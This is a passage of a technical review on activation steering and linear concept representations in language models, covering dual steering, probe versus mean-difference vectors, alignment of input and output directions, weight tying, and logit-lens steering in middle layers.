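| Add the probe, (1, 0) | (1.39, 0) | 19% | 77% | 4% | 0.36 |
| Fixed covariance, (1, −0.5) | (1.39, −0.69) | 32% | 65% | 3% | 0.26 |
| Constant language odds, (1, −1) | (1.39, −1.39) | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.26 |
| Dual steering | (1.39, −1.03) | 40% | 57% | 3% | 0.25 |

In the row for (1, −1), the probability of "friend" falls from 20% to 2%, which again shows that constant log-odds do not guarantee constant probabilities. Dual steering keeps the total probability of the English royal words constant and ends with the smallest divergence, but it raises the odds of French against English by a factor of 1.4. A researcher who cares only about keeping the relative odds of other concepts constant therefore has reason to prefer (1, −1).

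No method preserves "friend" here, because a two-dimensional vector has only one free coordinate once the gender score is fixed. The theorem guarantees the smallest possible off-target change, but that change may still be large. The advantage over the fixed covariance is also small, partly because the two methods agree at the starting point.

### Tests on Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

For the language model, Park, Nief and colleagues took 10,000 passages of web text from the C4 collection and computed final context embeddings for the first 256 tokens of each. They compiled more than 300 word pairs for four concepts: verb⇒third-person ("maintain"/"maintains"), verb⇒ing, verb⇒past and English⇒French. They kept the contexts in which the three most likely next words all came from one side of a concept's pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. They built the probes from some of these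 contexts and tested them on the rest.

In MetaCLIP-2, captions act as contexts and images as words. The concepts included blue⇒red and yellow⇒green for generated pictures of coloured shapes, and dog⇒cat and carrot⇒broccoli for photographs. For example, a picture of a dog with a bicycle is paired with a picture of a cat with a bicycle. A picture that contains both a dog and a cat has no counterpart, so steering should not change its probability.

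They compared dual steering with plain addition of the same vector, and plotted three measures of damage against the probability of the target concept:

- the total probability of the counterfactual pairs, which should stay constant;
- the KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering;
- the change in the ranking of off-target items, weighted towards items that were probable at the start.

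Dual steering and plain addition both brought the target concept close to a probability of 1. In the main comparisons, on English⇒French, yellow⇒green and carrot⇒broccoli, dual steering did better on all three measures. One prompt ended in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", which Gemma would continue with verbs such as "maintain" or "operate". Dual steering towards the third person moved probability directly to "maintains" and "operates", while plain addition gave a large share to unrelated words such as "to" along the way. For the caption "a photo of one cat", plain addition towards "dog" made a picture with both animals the most probable at intermediate steps.

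Plain addition sometimes did about as well, depending largely on the choice of vector. Park, Nief and colleagues built each direction in two ways, as the average difference between context vectors λ and as the average difference between dual vectors φ(λ). Adding the first kind directly to λ kept the total probability of the paired words nearly constant for several concepts and caused little off-target divergence, though the ranking of off-target items could still shift a lot. They argue that plain addition is harmless if it moves probability only among the paired words, which is easiest when those words already have almost all the probability.

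The distinction between the two spaces also suggests a simpler reason. The average difference between "He is the" and "She is the" contexts is a displacement in the primal space, so adding it to λ avoids the mismatch that arises with a vector meant for computing scores. On this view, dual steering with a difference of context vectors makes the reverse mistake, yet it still preserved the off-target distribution better in most comparisons.

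The tests measure only the distribution of the next word, so they do not show whether longer generated text improves. The baseline is plain addition, so it remains unclear how much dual steering would gain over the fixed covariance, which takes much less computation. In every test context, the model already gave a fairly high probability to a word from the pairs. Park, Nief and colleagues leave steering in middle layers to future work.

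### Filters and patterns

The same problem arises in brain research. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal s plus a heartbeat d, and the second records only the heartbeat, so the readings are (s + d, d). Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers s, which corresponds to the weights (1, −1), called a filter. But the signal appears only in the first channel, so its activation pattern is (1, 0).

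Steering with the filter, by adding (1, −1) to the readings, would raise the apparent signal by 2 but also lower the apparent heartbeat by 1. Adding the pattern (1, 0) raises the signal by 1 and leaves the heartbeat unchanged.

In their second example, the readings for two experimental conditions have the averages (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the channels are correlated. Only the first channel differs between conditions, but the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). It gives twice the weight to the uninformative channel because that channel helps to cancel the noise in the other one. The classifier's output correlates with the condition at 0.92, against 0.83 for the first channel alone. To convert the filter w back into a pattern, they multiply it by the covariance of the data:

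pattern ∝ Cov(x) w.

In this example, it gives the correct answer, (1, 0). The two vectors point the same way if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which Haufe and colleagues consider very unlikely in real recordings.

Applied to a language model's last layer, their formula would turn the probe γ_W into Cov(λ) γ_W, where the covariance is taken over context vectors. The causal inner product gives Cov(γ)^(−1) γ_W. These agree only if Cov(λ) is proportional to Cov(γ)^(−1), meaning that the context vectors vary equally in every direction after whitening. The theory doesn't require this. The two formulas also have different purposes. A pattern describes how the data vary with the probe's score, while the causal inner product is meant to give a step that doesn't affect other concepts. If the French texts in a sample are mostly about men, the pattern for French will also include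 a male component.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on image classifiers in *Navigating Neural Space*. They created datasets in which they controlled a concept, for example by stamping a date on some photographs of skin lesions or brightening some X-rays of hands, so they could compare each estimated direction with the effect of adding the concept to the same image. Filters separated images with and without the concept better than patterns did, while patterns lay closer to the true direction, in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three controlled datasets. The second result is less surprising given that the pattern for a concept with two values is the difference between the two groups' averages, and the true direction in this test was itself a difference between paired images.

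In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) apply the distinction to sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to break a model's internal vectors into many separate features. They use a feature's decoder weights as its direction, because the encoder weights detect the feature and the decoder weights rebuild the vector from it.

### Probe weights against mean differences

Evidence from language models mostly comes from middle layers, where the theory of dual steering does not directly apply, but it supports the same conclusion. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) compared steering vectors at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as refusing requests and seeking wealth. One vector was the mean difference between the model's internal vectors for answers with and without the behaviour. Another was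 the weight vector of a classifier that distinguished the two kinds of answer. The mean difference did better on every behaviour, with an average accuracy of 75% by the paper's figures, against 57% for the classifier weights. On refusal, the mean difference reached 90% and the classifier weights 80%. On self-awareness, they reached 80% and 36%.

Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is the best single vector for moving the negative examples onto the positive ones, as measured by squared distance. The average always minimises squared distance, so the proof doesn't show that the mean difference has the best effect on the model's output. Some of the gap in their experiment could also come from a classifier vector that was too short, because they set its length by a separate rule and chose the best multiplier for each method from the range 0.5 to 3.

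Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, removed this difficulty by adjusting the strength of every vector until it had the same side effect, which they measured as the average KL divergence of the model's predictions on neutral sentences. They also replaced the choice between two vectors with a continuous family,

w_r ∝ (Σ + rI)^(−1) Δμ,

where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance of the internal vectors within each class. If r is very large, w_r points along Δμ. As r shrinks, w_r moves towards the best linear classifier for classes with the same bell-shaped spread. The expression resembles step 2 of the dual steering algorithm, but the conversion runs the other way. Sadeghi and Becker start from a displacement and divide by the covariance of the internal vectors to get a probe, whereas dual steering starts from a probe and divides by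 the covariance of the unembedding vectors to get a displacement. Multiplying their classifier by the covariance of the internal vectors returns Δμ, as Haufe's formula predicts.

They tested the family on truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. At the main layer of every model, the best steering vector was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The same pattern appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They were less certain which vector steers best. For sentiment, a vector between the two ends of the family was 27–56% more effective than the mean difference, but the advantage shrank or vanished when they used matching texts for probing and steering. The difference between the best probe and the best steering vector was less clear for a third concept, whether the model could reach a correct answer to a factual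 question.

Probes and steering vectors need different rules when researchers move them from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map M from the internal vectors of model A to those of model B, and another map N from B back to A. A steering vector v is a displacement, so it becomes Mv. A probe w scores B's vectors after N maps them back to A, so it becomes N^T w. Under these rules, the transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of B's own probes. The mean differences, used as steering vectors, kept a smaller share of their steering effect in 11 of 12 model pairs. However, nine of the 12 pairs were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

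## Do input and output directions line up after training, with and without shared weights?

The causal inner product predicts the context direction λ_W from the output direction γ_W. Researchers can also measure the two directions separately in a trained model and compare them. The training loss does not determine the angle between them, because a change of coordinates can alter that angle without changing any prediction. But gradient descent may still favour weights in which the two directions align. The same question arises for the token matrices W_E and W_U, especially in models that use one matrix for both.

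### How gradient descent could align contexts and outputs

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues study contexts and outputs using a small mathematical model of language. The model has a list of hidden yes/no concepts, such as royal or not and female or not, and each word has its own combination of values for all the concepts. A context settles some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open. The model replaces the transformer with two lookup tables, one with a vector f(d) for every kind of context d and one with a vector g(c) for every word c. The softmax formula combines them, so f corresponds to λ(x) and g to γ(y).

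Suppose that female words have the same log-odds a against their male counterparts in every context that leaves gender open. Then for every gender pair and every such context,

f(d) · (g(female word) − g(male word)) = a.

These dot products determine the component of the difference that lies in the span of the f(d), so the differences for "queen"/"king" and "woman"/"man" have the same component in that span. The condition on the log-odds holds if the concepts are independent of each other. But if male and female words are equally likely, a is zero and the differences have no component in the span. The gender direction then has to come entirely from contexts that determine gender.

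After a context that settles on "female", the model should give "king" almost no probability compared with "queen", which pushes the log-odds towards infinity. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the training problem. Let u₁ be the vector of a context that settles on female, u₀ that of a context that settles on male, and v the output difference of one gender pair. The loss is the sum over all pairs of

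exp(−v · u₁) + exp(v · u₀).

If the context vectors stay fixed, each v is a classifier that has to separate the same two points, u₁ and u₀. Gradient descent on an exponential loss converges to the direction that separates the classes with the widest margin. That direction is the same for every pair, so all the output differences become parallel.

When the context vectors also learn, the two sides pull each other into line. The simplest case has one vector on each side and the loss L = exp(−u · v). A gradient step of size η gives

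u → u + ηLv, v → v + ηLu.

At each step, u gains ηL times v and v gains ηL times u, so the sum u + v grows by a factor of 1 + ηL and the difference u − v shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηL. For example, if u starts at (1, 0) and v at (0, 1), one step with ηL = 0.1 moves them to (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) and raises their cosine from 0 to about 0.2. Over many steps, the cosine tends to 1. Jiang and colleagues extend the argument to a set of word pairs, whose output differences end up parallel to each other and to u₁ − u₀. They assume that all the vectors start at right angles and that the input vectors have equal lengths, as do the output vectors. Random vectors in many dimensions nearly satisfy these assumptions.

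This is consistent with the freedom to change coordinates. Such a change leaves the loss the same but affects gradient descent, because its steps add u to v in the coordinates that the weights use. The alignment therefore comes from the starting point and the training method. The proof also covers only a simplified problem, with lookup tables instead of a transformer and one concept at a time.

A second result is that, if the model has learned the right probabilities, the context shift that settles one concept is at right angles to the output difference of any unrelated concept. This is the counterpart of the lemma λ_W · γ_Z = 0. If the concepts are also "matched", meaning each has the same direction on the input and output sides, their output directions are at right angles under the ordinary dot product. That could explain why the ordinary dot product worked fairly well on LLaMA-2. Jiang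 and colleagues warn that both the one-word-per-combination assumption and the matching can fail in real language models.

### Alignment in simulations and in LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues simulated three to seven concepts with random dependencies between them and trained the two tables to fill in missing values. The average cosine between context differences and output differences was between 0.97 and 0.99, or between 0.93 and 0.98 with Adam, the type of optimiser used to train most language models.

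The match weakened when some combinations of concepts had no word. The average cosine between context and output differences fell to 0.86 with ten concepts and 0.70 with twelve. The output differences stayed nearly parallel to one another (0.95 and 0.90), but the context differences did not (0.78 and 0.55). Jiang and colleagues suggest that the larger problems may have needed more training, or that the missing words introduced new near-zero probabilities that changed the vectors' directions. Real vocabularies have many such gaps, so these runs probably resemble language models more closely than runs with a word for every combination.

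One test on LLaMA-2-7B used 150 sentence pairs for each of four language pairs, sampled from a collection of translated books. For each language pair, it compared the average difference between the sentences' final context embeddings with the 27 output directions that Park and colleagues had estimated. The similarity was relatively high for the matching language pair, nearly as high for related language pairs and low for unrelated concepts.

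This is weaker evidence for matching than it seems, because the cosine can be positive even if the directions do not match. If French contexts make French words more likely, the context difference has a positive dot product with the French output direction by definition. The lemma λ_W · γ_W > 0 also implies a positive cosine. Only a cosine near 1 would favour matching over a general pair of dual directions. Jiang and colleagues also plotted absolute values, which hide the sign, and did not compare the context differences with Cov(γ)^(−1) γ_W.

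Their other test uses sentence pairs from the Winograd Schema, such as "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" and the same sentence ending in "heavy". They compared the difference between the context vectors at the first word that differs with the output difference of the same two words. Matching pairs had an average cosine of 0.042 and a maximum of 0.161, compared with 0.011 and 0.081 for mismatched pairs. The cosine of two random directions in LLaMA-2 has a standard deviation of 0.016. Comparing the context differences with averaged concept directions gave higher values, up to 0.31 for wide/narrow against small⇒big. So the context and output directions are somewhat aligned in LLaMA-2, but far less than in the simulations, where they were nearly identical.

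### What equivalent models have to share

A finding about one trained model could be specific to its weights. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, ask which linear properties must also hold in every other model with the same next-word probabilities. Earlier theorems showed that two such models differ by an invertible matrix, but only if the models have equal dimension and their context vectors and the differences between their output vectors both span the whole space.

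Marconato and colleagues drop both conditions. They start from the fact that a component of λ(x) has no effect on the predictions if it is at right angles to every output difference. For example, if all output differences lie in one plane of a three-dimensional space, the context vectors' coordinate perpendicular to that plane can take any value without changing the predictions. Equivalent models therefore need to agree, up to an invertible map, only on the parts of their vectors that affect the dot products. Context differences that are parallel in one model may not be parallel in an equivalent model whose vectors vary in the unused coordinate.

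Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, several linear properties hold either in all equivalent models or in none. One of their motivating examples is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". But γ_W and λ_W can be equal in one model and differ in an equivalent one, because a change of coordinates transforms the two sides differently. Identifiability can therefore explain why both sides have concept directions, but not why those directions would coincide.

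Two later papers derive concept directions in related ways. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) derives parallel word differences and the success of linear probes from an identifiability result. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) starts from a table of which words follow which contexts in the training text. In a well-trained model, the geometry of the word and context vectors comes from factorising this table, and concepts appear as the table's principal components. Each component has a pattern over words and a pattern over contexts, so every concept appears in both spaces. If the factorisation splits each component's strength evenly, the concept lies along the same axis in both spaces. An uneven split combined with a change of coordinates can put the concept along different axes.

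### One matrix for two jobs

The other comparison is between the token matrices W_E and W_U, which weight tying makes identical.

Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, trace weight tying to Press and Wolf (2017) and Inan and colleagues (2017). Both papers used it in recurrent networks, the main language models before transformers, where it improved predictions and saved parameters. Tying saves a larger share of parameters in small models. Pythia-70M has 73% of its parameters in its separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and tying them would cut its total from 70 million to 45 million. In Pythia-2.8B the two matrices hold only 9%. Chung and colleagues (2020) later found that a multilingual transformer had a slightly higher average score on a set of language tasks with separate matrices (62.7) than with a shared one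 (62.3).

Tying the embedding and unembedding matrices restricts the most direct path from input to output. Ignoring the final normalisation, the token embedding e(a) of the current word a contributes e(a) · γ(b) to the score of each possible next word b, where γ(b) is the unembedding vector of b. With a shared matrix this is e(a) · e(b), which is symmetric in a and b. The direct path then gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", although only the first order is common in text. It also gives each word a score for following itself equal to the squared length of its vector. If all the vectors had the same length, no other word could score higher.

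The layers can correct this. The second part of the first layer works on each position separately, so it can add a vector m(a) that depends mainly on the current word. The score of b after a becomes

(e(a) + m(a)) · e(b),

which need not be symmetric. For instance, m("Barack") can contain a component along e("Obama") while m("Obama") contains none along e("Barack"). The layer can also subtract e(a) to stop the model from repeating the word. A tied transformer can therefore learn one-way word sequences, but it has to spend some of its first layer's capacity on them.

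Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024) argue in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis* that weight tying assumes words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Words that fit the same contexts need similar scores in those contexts, so their output vectors tend to be similar, and tying makes their input vectors similar too. This suits "king" and "queen", which fit many of the same contexts and also have similar effects on the text that follows. It suits "a" and "an" less well, because the text before them is often the same but the words that can directly follow them are almost entirely different.

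### Which models share the matrix

The table combines the models that Lopardo and colleagues list with those in *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026), which proposes replacing the input matrix with a fixed code for each token's spelling.

| Family | One shared matrix | Separate matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B and larger |
| Llama | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3 |
| OLMo | OLMo-1B (February 2024) | OLMo-1B-0724, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |
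| Gemma | Gemma, Gemma 3 | |
| DeepSeek | | DeepSeek-V3 |
| SmolLM | SmolLM2 | |
| GPT-Neo and Pythia | smaller GPT-Neo models | Pythia |

Small models mostly tie their input and output matrices, while models with many billions of parameters mostly do not. The models in the two papers all date from 2025 or earlier, except Shravan's own LightningLM series of 2026, which has no learned input table to share. For other open models from 2026, the configuration file released with the weights normally shows whether the matrices are tied.

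### Comparing the trained matrices

Lopardo and colleagues compared the embedding and unembedding matrices of untied models with each other and with the shared matrix of a similar tied model. For each comparison, they measured the cosine between each word's two vectors and averaged it over the vocabulary. They did this with the original vectors, after the best-fitting rotation or reflection, and after the best-fitting unrestricted linear map.

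| Matrices compared | As they stand | After a rotation | After a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B-0724: input and output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| OLMo: untied output and tied matrix | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| OLMo: untied input and tied matrix | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| Pythia-2.8B: input and output | −0.001 | 0.456 | 0.518 |
| Pythia output and GPT-Neo-2.7B tied matrix | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
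| Pythia input and GPT-Neo-2.7B tied matrix | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.507 |

In the first column, cosines near zero are expected between two separately trained models because their coordinates are unrelated. But the input and output matrices of an untied model share a residual stream, so their cosines of 0.012 and −0.001 mean that a word's token embedding is, on average, nearly perpendicular to its unembedding vector. Weight tying forces this cosine to be 1.

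A linear map recovers part of one matrix from the other, so the two still hold related information. Some of Pythia's 0.518 cosine would appear even for unrelated vectors, since a large map can fit noise. If the map is fitted and scored on the same tokens, unrelated vectors would give a cosine of about √(d/n) for d dimensions and n tokens, which is 0.23 for Pythia-2.8B, with 2,560 dimensions and 50,257 tokens. The measured values are well above this, but the map leaves much of each vector unexplained.

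Lopardo and colleagues also compared each word's ten nearest neighbours, which do not change when a matrix is rotated. The input and output neighbours of a word overlap by 61% in Pythia, 46% in OLMo-1B-0724 and 37% in Qwen3-8B. So separate matrices often group the same words together but use different directions.

Whole-word vectors are only indirect evidence about concepts, since the vector of "queen" contains much besides gender. A short calculation relates the two for randomly chosen words a and b. On average,

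(e(a) − e(b)) · (γ(a) − γ(b)) = 2 × (average of e(a) · γ(a) − ē · γ̄),

where ē and γ̄ are the average vectors of the two matrices. If a word's two vectors are perpendicular on average and the average vectors are too, the differences between random words will not align either. Gender could be an exception. Checking would take only the averages of "queen" minus "king" and similar differences in both matrices, but Lopardo and colleagues compared whole-word vectors and not concept directions.

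Shravan's comparison of six models suggests that input embeddings are arranged mainly by spelling. The nearest neighbours of "run" were mostly forms like "Run", or "run" with a space or a full stop in front, while "running", "runner" and "ran" were not among the closest. The pattern held for tied and untied models, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. A small distance between "run" and "Run" does not show whether capitalisation or gender has a consistent direction.

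### Why the shared matrix resembles an output matrix

In both model families in the table, the tied matrix is closer to the untied output matrix than to the untied input matrix. For OLMo, the cosine after a linear map is 0.719 with the output matrix and 0.525 with the input matrix. The tied OLMo matrix also shares 73% of its nearest neighbours with the untied output matrix and 50% with the untied input matrix. For Qwen3, these figures are 71% and 37%. The difference is much smaller between GPT-Neo (tied) and Pythia (untied), at 41% and 37%. Pythia's input and output matrices resemble each other more than either resembles GPT-Neo's matrix, so differences between the two training runs may matter more than tying.

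Lopardo and colleagues attribute the bias to the strength of the training signal. The output matrix feeds directly into the loss, while the signal for the input matrix passes back through every layer. In the untied OLMo-1B-0724, after 20,000 steps, the output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input vectors. Lopardo and colleagues also trained a tied OLMo-1B and separately recorded the gradients that the input and output sides contributed to the shared matrix. Over the first 1,000 steps, about 70% of the gradient, measured by length, came from the output side.

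To test whether this imbalance causes the bias, they multiplied the input-side gradient by five in a new training run and stopped after 10,000 steps. The tied matrix's cosine with the untied input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its cosine with the untied output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction but tiny. If the 30% and 70% shares had otherwise stayed the same, the input side would have supplied about two thirds of the gradient, yet the tied matrix was still much more similar to the output matrix than to the input matrix.

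The shift may have been small partly because the untied input matrix had barely moved from its random starting values at 10,000 steps, which left little learned input structure for the tied matrix to resemble. Runs of 1,000 steps gave even smaller shifts, with the output cosine falling from 0.197 to 0.190 when the input gradient was ten times larger. The fivefold change also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, while its performance improved on some question sets and declined on others.

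The evidence that weight tying harms the early layers is also uncertain. Lopardo and colleagues trained a tuned lens, which corrects each layer's vector before applying the output matrix, and measured how far its predictions were from the model's final ones. At the input layer, the gap was 9.2 bits for the tied OLMo and 7.0 for the untied one, 17 for GPT-Neo (tied) and 7 for Pythia (untied), and 25 for Qwen3-4B (tied) and 12 for Qwen3-8B (untied). In the last two comparisons, the tied and untied curves began to converge around layer 10. They conclude that the first layers of tied models contribute less effectively, but acknowledge that later layers may make up for it.

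Some of these figures are implausibly large for a well-trained lens. By the measure Belrose and colleagues used for the tuned lens, a lens that ignored the text and gave every token equal probability would be off by at most 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and about 17 bits for Qwen3's larger vocabulary. GPT-Neo's 17 bits and Qwen3-4B's 25 bits exceed these limits, which suggests that the corrections had not finished training. The gap may therefore partly reflect how quickly a lens learns to correct tied vectors rather than how much information those vectors hold.

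The comparisons between models are also confounded. The two OLMo-1B models were trained on different versions of the data, the Qwen3 models differ in size, and each setting has only one training run. The recorded gradients don't have these problems because they come from a single model, so they are good evidence that the output side dominates early training, at least in OLMo-1B.

### Why tying does not make the two representations equal

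Tying the embedding and unembedding weights gives a concept the same direction, γ_W, in W_E and W_U. It does not change the conversion from γ_W to λ_W, because λ_W is a direction among context embeddings and the theorems that connect it to γ_W do not involve W_E.

When the four-word model also uses its unembedding vectors as token embeddings, gender has the direction (1, 0) in both matrices, but the direction that changes only gender is still (1, −1).

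The embedding and unembedding representations of a concept can differ even in a tied model with no layers. In such a model, the context embedding λ(x) is the token embedding of the last word. Changing that word from "king" to "queen" moves λ(x) by γ_W = (1, 0), which makes both French and the female words more likely. Because the change affects language as well as gender, the two contexts are not a valid pair, and γ_W is not an embedding representation of gender.

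Under the covariance recipe, λ_W points along γ_W only if multiplying γ_W by Cov(γ) leaves its direction unchanged. This holds for every concept if the unembedding vectors vary equally in all directions, which depends on the trained output matrix. Earlier results run against the idea that tying the weights helps. The ordinary dot product gave a fairly sensible pattern on LLaMA-2, which has separate input and output matrices, but not on Gemma-2B, which shares one matrix for both. Two models are too few to show that tying causes the difference, but the Gemma-2B result shows that output vectors can vary very unevenly across directions even when the matrix is shared.

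One can design a model whose token embeddings are the dual partners of its output vectors. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weight Tying*, propose Pseudo-Inverse Tying, which aims to make encoding a token and decoding it inverse operations. Each word has a vector z(y) in a shared table Z whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles. With a learned symmetric matrix T,

γ(y) = T z(y), e(y) = T^(−1) z(y).

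The sum of γ(y)γ(y)^T over the vocabulary is then T², which gives

e(y) = (Σ γγ^T)^(−1) γ(y).

This is the covariance recipe applied to a single word, apart from a constant factor and the subtraction of the mean. In such a model, "queen" minus "king" in the input matrix would point roughly along the λ_W the recipe predicts. Gu and colleagues derive the formula from the pseudo-inverse of the output matrix, a generalised inverse for matrices that are not square.

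When training started from existing models, this kind of tying gave a lower training loss than ordinary tying in six of seven cases. But when a model with 1.2 billion parameters was trained from scratch, the loss was 4.17, against 2.91 with ordinary tying. By default, Gu and colleagues freeze Z at its starting values, which are random when training starts from scratch. The differences "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" then remain unrelated whatever T the model learns, so the output matrix cannot develop common concept directions. Freezing Z may explain the higher loss, and a fair test of the dual arrangement would have to let Z learn.

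## Does an unembedding vector steer the model when it is added in a middle layer?

Steering at the last layer requires only the output matrix. Most researchers steer in a middle layer, where the effect of a direction from that matrix depends on how the remaining layers process it.

### The direct path and the indirect path

Suppose a researcher adds a vector v to the residual stream as it enters layer ℓ, at the last position in the text. Layers only add to the stream, so v is still part of the sum after the last layer. This is the direct path to the output. But every layer from ℓ onwards also receives a changed input and produces a changed output, and these changes make up the indirect path. If h_k is the original vector entering layer k and h′_k the changed one, the sum before the final normalisation changes by v + r, where

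r = [F_ℓ(h′_ℓ) − F_ℓ(h_ℓ)] + … + [F_(L−1)(h′_(L−1)) − F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))].

Without the final normalisation, the direct path would change the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by v · (γ("queen") − γ("king")), and the indirect path would change them by r · (γ("queen") − γ("king")).

The last-layer theory covers the direct path. Adding γ_W raises the logits of female words and may also raise those of French words, while adding λ_W changes only the odds for gender. The direct contribution is the same for every prompt, whether v is added at layer 5 or layer 25. It affects only the prediction of the next word at the position where v was added.

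No such formula exists for r. Later layers may amplify v, cancel it or turn it into something else, and the result can vary with the prompt. Attention can also carry the effect to later positions. When v is very short, r is roughly linear in v, so multiplying v by a matrix called the Jacobian gives approximately v + r.

Steering through the direct path can make "queen" the next word. For the model to write consistently about a woman, either the indirect path has to carry the concept, or the model has to get it from the word "queen" in the text it has already written.

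### Why the length of the vector matters

Many current models use RMSNorm as their final normalisation. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Before the learned factors are applied, the vector has length √d, where d is its number of dimensions. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, that length is 48.

Suppose a model of this size has a residual stream of length 200 after the last layer, and v has length 20, is at right angles to the stream, and points along γ("queen"), which has length 1. Through the direct path, v raises the logit of "queen" by 48 × 20/201 ≈ 4.8. If v had length 200, the logit would rise by 34, but the prompt's contribution to the logits would shrink by 29%. The rise cannot exceed 48 however long v is, and as it approaches 48, the prompt's contribution shrinks toward zero.

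A vector added in a middle layer can be much larger relative to the residual stream there than relative to the final one. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) found in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* that the residual stream of GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, is much shorter in the early layers than in later ones. If the stream in the invented model has length 50 at layer ℓ, a vector of length 20 is 40% as long as the stream there, but only 10% as long as the final one. Later layers also normalise their inputs, so this vector changes the direction of those inputs considerably. A vector long enough to steer the model through the direct path may therefore have a large and unpredictable indirect effect.

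### Vectors from the inverse of the output matrix

The most direct test of output vectors in earlier layers comes from Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), who turned the logit lens into a steering method in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. To steer towards "coffee", they computed the lens's logits for all words, set the logit for "coffee" to α times the largest logit, and converted the logits back into a vector that replaced the original residual stream vector.

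Converting back requires an inverse of the output matrix. The matrix has many more rows than columns, so it has no exact inverse, and Bhalla and colleagues used a low-rank pseudoinverse. With the full pseudoinverse, raising the logit of word y by c adds the vector

c (Σ γγ^T)^(−1) γ(y),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Gu and colleagues used the same expression for their token embeddings. Of all possible vectors, this one comes closest, in squared error, to raising the logit of y by c while leaving every other logit unchanged.

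This vector is neither the raw unembedding vector nor the λ_W of a concept. For the four-word model from the earlier sections, the table shows how much each vector changes each word's logit through the direct path, without normalisation. Each vector is scaled to raise the logit of "queen" by 1 relative to "king".

| Vector added | king | queen | roi | reine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vector of "queen", (1, 0) | 0 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
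| Pseudoinverse vector of "queen", (1, −1.5) | 0 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Covariance recipe for gender, (1, −1) | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

Adding the raw vector of "queen" raises "reine" most, because "reine" has a longer vector in the same general direction. The pseudoinverse vector raises "queen" more than every other word, including the other female word. The covariance recipe raises both female words equally.

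The low-rank version also discards part of the vector, normally the directions in which the output vectors vary least. Bhalla and colleagues measured how much a residual stream vector changed when they converted it to logits and back without any edit. The change was almost zero for Llama-2-7B, but 22% of the vector's length for GPT-2-small and 52% for Gemma-2-2B. The large loss on Gemma-2-2B is plausible given how unevenly the output vectors of the earlier Gemma-2B vary. The model's text still stayed about as coherent as before.

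### How well these vectors put a word into the text

Bhalla and colleagues steered GPT-2-small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B towards ten topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco. They used 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a favourite joke, and counted a success if the topic's word appeared in the 30 generated tokens. They compared six methods:

- the logit lens edit described above;
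- the same edit with the tuned lens;
- sparse autoencoder features whose labels matched the topic;
- the weights of a linear probe;
- a steering vector, the average difference between the model's internal vectors for contrasting sentences;
- ReFT-r1, a dictionary of directions trained with labels, which was available only for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers.

To put these methods on one scale, Bhalla and colleagues measured how far each edit moved the residual stream vector, relative to the vector's length. The two lens methods had the highest success rates at almost every edit size, though ReFT-r1 was competitive on Gemma. Autoencoders, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits. Among edits that kept the text about as coherent as unsteered text, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%.

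A vector computed from the output matrix alone, without training data, can steer a model from inside the network. But the test suits these vectors unusually well, because they are designed to raise one word's logit and success means that the word appears. The competing methods were also at a disadvantage. According to Bhalla and colleagues, some autoencoder labels were wrong (a "coffee" feature sometimes represented beans), and the probes and steering vectors picked up accidental properties of the training sentences.

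When the edits were very strong, all the methods made the models repeat themselves. Only the lens methods made them repeat words related to the topic, while the others made them repeat unrelated phrases. This hints that the lens vectors act through the direct path, where a vector that outweighs the rest of the residual stream makes the output matrix give the highest scores to the words the vector was built from.

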